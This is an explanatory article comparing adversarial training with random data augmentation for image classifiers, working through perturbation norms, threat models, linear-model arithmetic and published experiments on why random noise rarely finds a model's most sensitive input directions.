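# Adversarial training and data augmentation: covering a model's most sensitive input directions, and what it costs

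## Background: sensitivity, random changes and worst-case changes

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that raises the model's error as much as possible, and the model then trains on the changed input. Data augmentation also trains a model on changed inputs, but the changes follow a fixed recipe, such as a random crop or a little added noise, that ignores the model's weak points. Augmentation is routine and needs little computation. Adversarial training is not routine, though NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts it among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks. NIST also notes that it needs a lot of computation, because the search runs repeatedly during training.

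Adversarial training uses extra computation to search for worst-case changes because a network can classify an image correctly after a large random change and still fail after a tiny change chosen to cause an error. Most of the research on these changes uses image classifiers, and the definitions are easiest to state for them.

### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class; the highest-scoring class is the prediction. Its many adjustable values, called weights, are usually written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores for an image x fit the correct label y. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It rises from about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 to about 4.6 when it is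 0.01.

The forward pass computes the scores and the loss by working through the network's layers from input to output. The backward pass, or backpropagation, goes through the same layers in reverse and applies the chain rule at each one. This gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction opposite its gradient, then repeats the process with the next small batch of images.

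Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes when a pixel value changes and the weights stay fixed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently too. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain that training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

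Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the input gradient there is (4, −3, 0.5). For a small change to the image, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. Adding (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) therefore raises the loss by about 0.03 × (4 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.225. Adding (0.03, 0.03, −0.03) differs only in the signs of the last two changes, but it raises the loss by about 0.015, a fifteenth as much.

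A high-sensitivity direction is one in which a small step in input space changes the model's loss far more than a typical step of the same size. Three pixels are too few to show this well, because an average pattern of signs still changes the loss by about half the maximum. In a real image, with thousands of values, the typical change is a far smaller fraction of the worst-case change.

### How large is a change?

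Whether two changes are the same size depends on how size is measured, and two measures are common. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The change (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 0.052. For the change (0.05, 0, 0), both norms are 0.05. The first change is therefore smaller by L-infinity but slightly larger by L2.

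The way a change is measured determines what an attacker can do. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value, so the attacker can alter the whole image faintly. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust image models, set the limits that much of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the L-infinity limit is 4/255.

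The 255 comes from storing each colour value in eight bits, which gives 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full eight levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. But an attacker under that L2 limit can change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit allows. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model that withstands one may well fail on the other.

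Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm using the precision of stored images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. The standard budgets are several times larger than 1/255, and the argument for them is looser. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

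### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

A threat model, usually written Δ, is the set of input changes that an attacker is allowed to make. It usually contains every change δ whose norm is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. An adversarial example is an input changed within the threat model so that the model gets it wrong.

A full description also covers what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, which RobustBench assumes, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST explains that researchers study it to learn how well a system withstands a worst-case adversary.

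All claims of robustness are relative to Δ, which is a modelling choice. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say that the right set depends on the domain. Small rotations and smooth deformations of an image, for example, can be invisible to a person and still lie far outside a norm limit. Real attackers may also ignore norm limits. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. As Croce and colleagues say, resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient.

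Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size; with norm limits, the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, robust accuracy means the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly *under a stated attack*. This is an upper bound on the ideal figure because a better attack might cause more errors, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the attack and the budget.

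The bound is exact in one simple case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its accuracy was 98.4% on clean images and 1% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raised the loss. For a linear model of this type, the gradient gives the worst possible change within that budget, so 1% is the model's exact robust accuracy there. A shift of 0.25 would be large for photographs, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

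### What ordinary augmentation does

Random augmentation means training on copies of the data altered by random changes that don't depend on the model. For photographs, these are typically a random crop that shifts the frame, a left-right flip and sometimes added noise. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) describe the procedure in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. At each step, the program picks a batch of training images, applies a randomly drawn transformation to each, keeps the old labels and updates the weights as usual. Over many steps, this amounts to minimising the loss averaged over all the transformations, even though each step samples only one per image.

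Data augmentation helps because it varies details that don't affect the label, such as which way a cat faces. A training set shows each animal in one position, and a network with enough weights can fit accidents of position that don't help it classify new photographs. Chen and colleagues proved that, when a transformation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, averaging over it lowers variance, the extent to which the result depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. In a small experiment, they also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with random flips, and with flips and crops together, repeating the experiment fifteen times. Augmentation raised test accuracy, and it helped most when they halved the training data.

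The benefit depends on the transformation being plausible. If the altered images no longer resemble the ones the model will meet, averaging still lowers variance but introduces a bias. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. The bound has one term for how far augmentation moves the data distribution, one for how much the trained model depends on its particular training examples, and one for the model's sensitivity to which augmentations it happened to see. All three depend on what the paper calls the diameter, the furthest that any of the transformations can move an input. Augmentation does little to stop the model from memorising when the diameter is small, but the distortion dominates when it is large. This matches the familiar advice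 that mild augmentation helps and aggressive augmentation can hurt. The paper's experiments, which used slight rotations and shifts of small greyscale images, fit the theory.

Noise is an unusual form of augmentation because adding it to a photograph does not produce another typical photograph, so there is no natural symmetry for the model to learn. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it separately, as a way of smoothing the model's behaviour around each training point. Robey, Chamon and colleagues trace the technique back to 1992 in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). Noise is also the form of augmentation that looks most like a defence against small malicious changes, since random and adversarial changes can be exactly the same size. However, random changes are statistically independent of the image and the classifier, whereas an attacker crafts adversarial changes to fool that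 classifier on that image (*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, 2020).

### The discovery of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST's history includes theoretical work from 1988 and studies from 2004 of how spammers could get past linear spam filters. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported that deep image networks were also vulnerable. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently developed gradient-based attacks on smaller models that same year.

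Szegedy's group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, to find the change with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. On some datasets, including ImageNet, the altered images were so close to the originals that people could not see the difference. The same altered image also tended to fool other networks, including those with a different architecture and those trained on a different part of the data, so the flaw could not be an accident of one training run. The group also tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which helped somewhat, but running L-BFGS inside the training loop made the method too slow to be practical.

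These networks did well on ordinary test images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, start from the observation that classifiers that fail under worst-case changes are relatively robust to random noise. Mądry and colleagues write in their lecture notes that this is unsurprising in hindsight. Standard training aims for a low average loss on data from a given distribution and does not account for an adversary, so a model can reach a low average loss while failing on inputs that almost never occur by chance.

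### Two training goals

If the trouble lies in what training asks for, the remedy is to ask for something else, and there are two natural candidates. One is to minimise the average loss over random changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here r is the fixed distribution from which the random changes come, and 𝔼 stands for an average, over the data on the outside and over the changes on the inside. This is random augmentation. The other is to minimise the loss at the worst allowed change:

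$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard form of adversarial training a minimisation around a maximisation. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that highest loss. As written, this goal differs from that of training on random changes only in using the maximum loss over the changes instead of the average.

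If all the random changes come from Δ, their average loss can never exceed the maximum over Δ, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss. But a low average loss doesn't imply a low worst-case loss. Suppose that 1,000 changes are possible for some image, and that the loss is 0.1 for 999 of them and 8 for the last one. The average is only about 0.108, but an attacker who can find the one bad change can fool the model every time. A worst-case loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model. However, the guarantee is only as good as the search for the maximum, and for a deep network no practical search is certain to find it.

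Robey and colleagues state that the augmentation methods proposed so far do not produce classifiers robust enough to small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues report that adversarial training takes longer, may need more data and, with a full-sized training set, usually lowers clean accuracy. The open questions are how wide the gap between the two goals is in practice and what it takes to close it.

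## Why random changes almost never hit the worst direction

The gap between average and worst-case loss is easiest to measure for a linear score, where both have exact formulas. Most of the arithmetic also applies to deep networks, under conditions that researchers have partly tested.

### A linear score with 3,072 inputs

A linear model can classify a CIFAR-10 image by computing one score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , from the image's d = 3,072 values. It predicts one class when the score is positive and another when it is negative. If w has an L2 norm of 1 and its weights differ only in sign, each weight has an absolute value of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so no single pixel value matters much.

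An attacker who may change every value by up to ε does best to move each one the full distance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All 3,072 terms then push the score the same way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\approx\;55\,\varepsilon$$

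If each value instead moves by an independent, uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, the average shift is zero. Each random amount has variance ε²/3, and the variances of independent terms add up, so the variance of the shift is (ε²/3)(w₁² + w₂² + …) = ε²/3. Its standard deviation is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, which is 96 times smaller than the worst-case shift, even though both changes obey the same limits on each value. This is because the coordinates of an adversarial change add up, while those of random noise statistically cancel, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

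At the usual budget of 8/255, the worst shift is 1.74 and the standard deviation of the noise shift is 0.018. If an image has a score of 0.5, an attacker can flip the prediction by changing each value by about 2.3/255. Noise that uses the full 8/255 would flip it only on a draw nearly 28 standard deviations from the mean.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its mean, puts a number on how rare large shifts are. The chance that a random draw reaches even half of the worst shift satisfies

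$$\Pr\Big[w\cdot\delta\ge\tfrac12\varepsilon\sqrt d\Big]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\big(\tfrac12\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)^2}{\sum_i (2\varepsilon|w_i|)^2}\right)\;=\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{8}\right)\;=\;\exp(-384)$$

This is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The bound uses only the range of each term, so it also covers noise that moves each value by +ε or −ε, independently and with equal probability. That noise is as strong as the box allows, but the shift it causes has a standard deviation of only ε, 1/55 of the worst shift.

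Drawing more samples barely helps. The largest shift from a million uniform draws is typically about five standard deviations, or 5% of the worst shift. The gradient of this score is w, so an attacker can get all 3,072 signs from one backward pass.

### When the gap is smaller

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that, for L-infinity changes, the ratio between the random noise needed to flip a linear classifier's prediction and the smallest adversarial change is of the order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. This ratio of norms is largest, at √d, when all the weights are the same size. It falls to 1 when only one weight is nonzero, because the effects of noise on different pixel values can no longer cancel. A weight vector that points in a random direction gives about 0.8√d, or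 44 for CIFAR-10, so a wide gap is typical of a model that uses many inputs.

For L2 changes, the gap between the worst direction and a random one doesn't depend on the weights. A change of length ε shifts the score by ε if it points along w, the worst direction, and by about ε/√d if its direction is random. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this √d relation for linear classifiers, with explicit constants. Those constants imply that at d = 3,072, random noise must be at least 17 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to flip the prediction in even 1% of draws.

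Noise can be correlated across pixels. Concentrating its variance on a pattern that resembles w shrinks the gap, and noise that varies only along w hits the worst direction every time. But choosing that pattern requires knowing w, so the noise is no longer chosen independently of the model. Patterns chosen for other reasons do little to shrink the gap. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-19, a deep image network. The noise needed to change its predictions was mostly between ½√d and 2√d times the smallest adversarial change. It was above that range for some images with large white areas, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background.

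The same theory predicts that image classifiers should tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. On 8,000 ImageNet photographs, the predicted number of bits approximated well what VGG-19 needed. Most images kept their label even at 3 bits, which visibly damages a photograph.

### From flat boundaries to deep networks

A deep network has a curved decision boundary, the surface on which two classes get equal scores. But the linear result still holds if the boundary is nearly flat around the image. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for L2 changes and also covered an attacker who searches only part of the input space.

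Let r* be the smallest change that alters the prediction for an image. Choose m directions at random, allow only combinations of them, and let r_S be the smallest change of that kind that alters the prediction. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

$$\|r_S\|_2\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

A random m-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, including w. The part of w that an attacker confined to this subspace can use is about √(m/d) times as long as the whole, so the change must be about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest adversarial change. With m = 1, the change is plain random noise and must be about √d times as large. With m = 0.01d, the attacker gives up 99% of the dimensions but needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to notice in complex images.

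Extending the result to curved boundaries takes a condition on the curvature κ. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side. They take the smallest radius over both sides and all points, and define κ as 1 divided by that radius. A flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem requires, for every class k whose boundary is reasonably close,

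$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2\;\le\;\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where r^k is the smallest change that takes the image across the boundary with class k, and ζ₂ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on the chosen probability of failure. When this holds, the factor √(d/m) is correct to within constants close to 1 for large m.

For m = 0.01d, the condition requires the radius to be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three networks and found them close to flat, except where boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. Slices can also be highly curved, depending on the directions chosen, as examples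 in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* show.

The better evidence is that measurements match the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They compared the smallest change within a random subspace that altered the network's classification with the smallest such change overall. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m), for subspaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of the full dimension. They also built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random, with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. An overlay of these words too faint for people to see changed the network's classification.

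Random restrictions weaken an attacker more under an L-infinity limit than under an L2 limit. If only m of the d pixel values may change, the attacker can use only m of the d terms in the sum of absolute weights, so the budget must grow by a factor of d/m to compensate, compared with √(d/m) under L2. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confirmed both rules in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran a multi-step gradient attack inside random subspaces against networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they rescaled the budget by the predicted factor, the curves of attack success for different subspaces nearly coincided. Success fell substantially only once the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the dimensions. The rules come from a linear model, so Godfrey and colleagues take their fit as support for the view that adversarial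 examples arise from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions.

Larger images make models more vulnerable, to some extent. In one of the earliest accounts, Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the estimate to √d, because designers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs. They proved the √d growth for most standard architectures before training, and found in experiments that it persists afterwards unless the training includes strong regularisation, an added penalty that keeps the model smooth.

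### What each kind of training penalises

The two training goals can now be compared term by term. For a small change δ, Taylor's expansion approximates the loss as

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves.

Let δ be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The term g·δ is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different coordinates also average to zero and only the squares remain:

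$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H and equals d times the average curvature of the loss over all directions. Training on small noise therefore penalises this average, and a steep slope in the loss has no first-order effect on the penalty.

A slope in the model's output does have an effect, as Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) show for the squared error in *Staying on the Manifold*. Suppose that the model has a single output f and that L = ½(f − y)². Then

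$$\mathrm{tr}\,H\;=\;\|\nabla f\|_2^2+(f-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 f$$

Where the model fits the data, f = y and the last term vanishes, leaving a penalty of (σ²/2)‖∇f‖² on the gradient of the output. This simplification comes from a 1995 analysis by Christopher Bishop and is exact only when the fit is perfect. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reports that the dropped term has a significant effect on training when the noise is added to the weights instead of the input.

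For the worst case, the first-order term survives. An attacker chooses δ to make g·δ as large as possible, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Here ‖g‖_* is the dual norm, the largest value of g·δ over all changes δ of size 1. It is the gradient's L2 norm for L2 changes and its L1 norm for L-infinity changes, because in the L-infinity case every coordinate can contribute its full absolute value. The three-pixel gradient (4, −3, 0.5) has an L1 norm of 7.5, and multiplying by 0.03 gives the worst-case rise of 0.225 found earlier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images amounts to adding (ε/2)‖g‖_* to the loss. For L2 changes, this is the penalty that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

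When a one-output model fits its data exactly, the squared error is at its minimum, so g = 0, and both goals depend to leading order on ½(∇f·δ)². The maximum of this quantity over changes of L2 length ε is ½ε²‖∇f‖². Its average over random changes of the same length is ½ε²‖∇f‖²/d, which is 3,072 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image. In this case, training on noise penalizes ‖∇f‖², as training on worst-case changes does, but far more weakly for changes of equal size.

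Stronger noise could in principle match the penalty, but it would hide the image. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel value, half the distance from black to white. At the L-infinity budget of 8/255, it would need a standard deviation of up to 1.74, more than the whole range. The small-change approximation fails at much lower noise levels. Training experiments are needed to measure how much robustness milder noise provides.

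Flips, crops and other changes that yield plausible photographs have a different limitation. Many researchers believe that natural images lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Jacobsen and colleagues worked out that when random changes stay within the directions tangent to such a surface, the penalty applies only to the part of the gradient along it, and not to slopes that lead off it. Godfrey and colleagues cite two studies in which adversarial changes tended to point off the surface, in directions that plausible augmentation cannot reach. Adversarial examples also exist on the surface, so this explains only part of the failure.

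### Average and largest gain

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so its sensitivity to the input is a matrix, called the Jacobian J. It has one row for each class and one column for each input value, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. For CIFAR-10, J is 10 × 3,072. A small input change δ changes the outputs by about Jδ.

The singular values of J measure how strongly it stretches different input directions. The largest, s₁, is the greatest output change per unit of L2 input change, and it occurs along the steepest direction. Each later singular value is the greatest such change among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because J has ten rows, at most ten singular values are nonzero, so at least 3,062 of these 3,072 perpendicular directions around an image have no effect on the outputs to first order.

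Noise measures the average. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive the expected squared output change under Gaussian noise with variance σ² as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2\;=\;\sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2\;=\;\sigma^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_{10}^2)$$

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The average squared gain over directions of unit length is therefore ‖J‖_F²/3,072, and the largest is s₁². Even if all ten singular values were equal, the average would be about 307 times smaller than the maximum. If one of them dominates, the factor approaches 3,072.

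Adversarial training acts on the largest gain. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes this link through the operator norm, which is the largest output change over all input changes of a given size. When both changes are measured in L2, it equals s₁. A standard method for computing it starts with any direction, passes it forward through the Jacobian and back through its transpose, rescales it, and repeats. Each round brings the direction closer to the most sensitive one. A multi-step gradient attack does much the same with the network itself.

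When a model has few outputs, its average and maximum sensitivity limit each other. With ten outputs, s₁ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √10·s₁, so a model with a small enough Frobenius norm has no steep direction left. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) applies this by using the squared Frobenius norm as an approximate upper bound on the worst-case loss under L2 attack. For L-infinity attacks, it uses the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries. Some training methods that need less computation penalise such norms directly. Wu and Li also point out that the gradient of the loss can be small simply because the loss is small, while the Jacobian remains large. The loss can therefore look flat around a confident, correct prediction even when a small change to the input would make the prediction wrong.

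### Why nobody can list the directions once

In a deep network, the gradient depends on the input, so the steep directions differ from image to image and a trainer has to search for them each time. In a linear model with fixed weights w, they are the same for all images, so a trainer could compute them once and add them to the augmentation recipe.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As Novak and colleagues explain, such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a different affine map, a linear map plus a constant, in each. Which map applies depends on which units are active. A toy network with two inputs and two units shows the effect:

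$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;3x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\;-x_1+2x_2)$$

At the input (1, 0), only the first unit is active and the gradient is (3, −1). At (0, 1), only the second is active and the gradient is (−1, 2). To raise the output at (1, 0) as fast as possible within an L-infinity limit, an attacker increases x₁ and decreases x₂. The same change at (0, 1) lowers the output as fast as possible. An image network has many thousands of units, and the gradient of its loss also depends on the correct label and on which wrong class is closest.

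Training also changes the model's most sensitive directions. Suppose an update reduces the weight of 3 in the first unit to 0.5, so that the model is no longer overly sensitive to x₁. The gradient at (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −1), and the steepest L2 direction now runs mostly along x₂. A list of adversarial changes stored before the update would still contain the old direction, which now affects the model less. The training method that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analyse therefore generates each change "on the fly" using the current weights.

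A single image also has more than one adversarial direction. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for sets of perpendicular directions that each fool the model. If we treat the boundary as flat and the L2 budget is c times the distance to it, up to c² perpendicular directions reach it, each tilted partly towards the steepest one. A budget four times that distance allows up to sixteen. These directions still fill a negligible share of the input space, so random draws keep missing them.

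The most sensitive directions are somewhat related across models, because an image altered to fool one network often fools another, as Szegedy's group found. A list of directions computed once would therefore catch some weaknesses, but it would miss those that appear as the weights adapt to the list.

### A few steep directions, or a region that fills the space?

A recent finding seems to contradict this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole region of image space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, this region spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class span about 10 dimensions by the same measure.

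To sample the region, they started from images of pure random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the chosen class, stopping once it passed 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal axis. The ratio is 3,072 if the variance is equal along every axis and 1 if it all lies along one axis. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's region spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

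Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so an image of a cat is never far from the region for "truck". They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this across 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench. The most robust network's regions still had about 250 dimensions, far more than photographs occupy. In a few of the robust networks' lowest-dimensional classes, with a participation ratio of roughly 80 to 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer, while samples from the standard network looked like noise.

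The two pictures are consistent because they measure different things. The Jacobian counts the directions in which a small step changes the output, while the participation ratio counts the directions in which the class region extends, and a region extends furthest where the output does not change. For example, the linear score has one sensitive direction, w, and the images it confidently assigns to a class fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. If we start from uniform noise and move along w until the score is high enough, the variance in the other 3,071 directions stays the same, so the participation ratio would be about 3,071. A figure of 3,060 is therefore close to what a model with very few steep directions should produce.

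The sampling method may account for part of the figure. If the region lies very close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples keep the shape of the starting noise. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, along every axis, and the variances measured for standard networks form a narrow peak near 0.1. The two results that Salvatore and colleagues present as separate predictions are also linked, because a short path from the noise gives both a small distance to the region and a high dimension. However, they also measured the distance from natural images, and it correlated strongly with the distance from noise.

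High dimension alone does not bring the boundary close enough for an attack to reach. Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, and find that each of the D − d missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid. The squared distance is about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for one that fills the space. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to every value has a squared length of only 3. Something else must explain the difference, and a steep gradient is the obvious candidate.

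A linear classifier has a participation ratio near 3,071 however robust it is, so the linear picture cannot explain the drop to about 250, which must come from the way robust networks bend their boundaries. These networks respond less to small steps, but over long distances they stop assigning a class in far more directions, and so reject much of the noise that a standard network would accept. Salvatore and colleagues also object that local linearity cannot be the full explanation, because attacks that take many steps and recompute the gradient each time beat attacks that take one. This is a fair objection to treating the network as linear across the whole budget, but random changes do not need exact linearity to cancel. None of the 18 networks was trained to shrink its regions, so the correlation does not show whether a smaller region produces robustness or merely accompanies it.

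## Testing whether augmentation alone is enough

If random changes to a high-dimensional input mostly cancel, training on small noise should give little protection against a worst-case attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 with noise of the same size as the attack. They trained maxout networks, a type of deep network, on MNIST handwritten digits and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, while a network trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

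Two control networks trained on random noise instead. For one, the noise moved each pixel by either +0.25 or −0.25, and the error rate under attack was 86.2%. This is the closest comparison, because the noise differs from an FGSM change only in its signs. For the other, the noise moved each pixel by a uniformly random amount between those limits, and the error rate was 90.4%, slightly worse than with no defence. Both networks had an average confidence above 97% in their wrong answers.

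A stronger attack could only raise these error rates, so the conclusion that training on noise fails would still hold, but 17.9% may understate how often the adversarially trained network can fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that training on random noise instead of adversarial images did not help against adversarial examples.

### The case for noise

A test at one fixed budget can miss partial progress, because noise training might push the decision boundary away from the images but not far enough to change the result at ε = 0.25. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) therefore measured the distance from the images to the boundary in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that adversarial examples and errors under larger random noise are two signs of the same weakness, so reducing one should reduce the other.

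Their argument starts from a linear classifier and an image x₀ that it classifies correctly. Let μ be the share of copies that it gets wrong after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. The L2 distance from x₀ to the nearest error is then exactly

$$d(x_0,E)\;=\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where E is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. An error rate that looks harmless at that distance therefore implies an adversarial example very close to the image.

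To test whether deep networks follow the formula, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell near the linear prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, because its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would predict.

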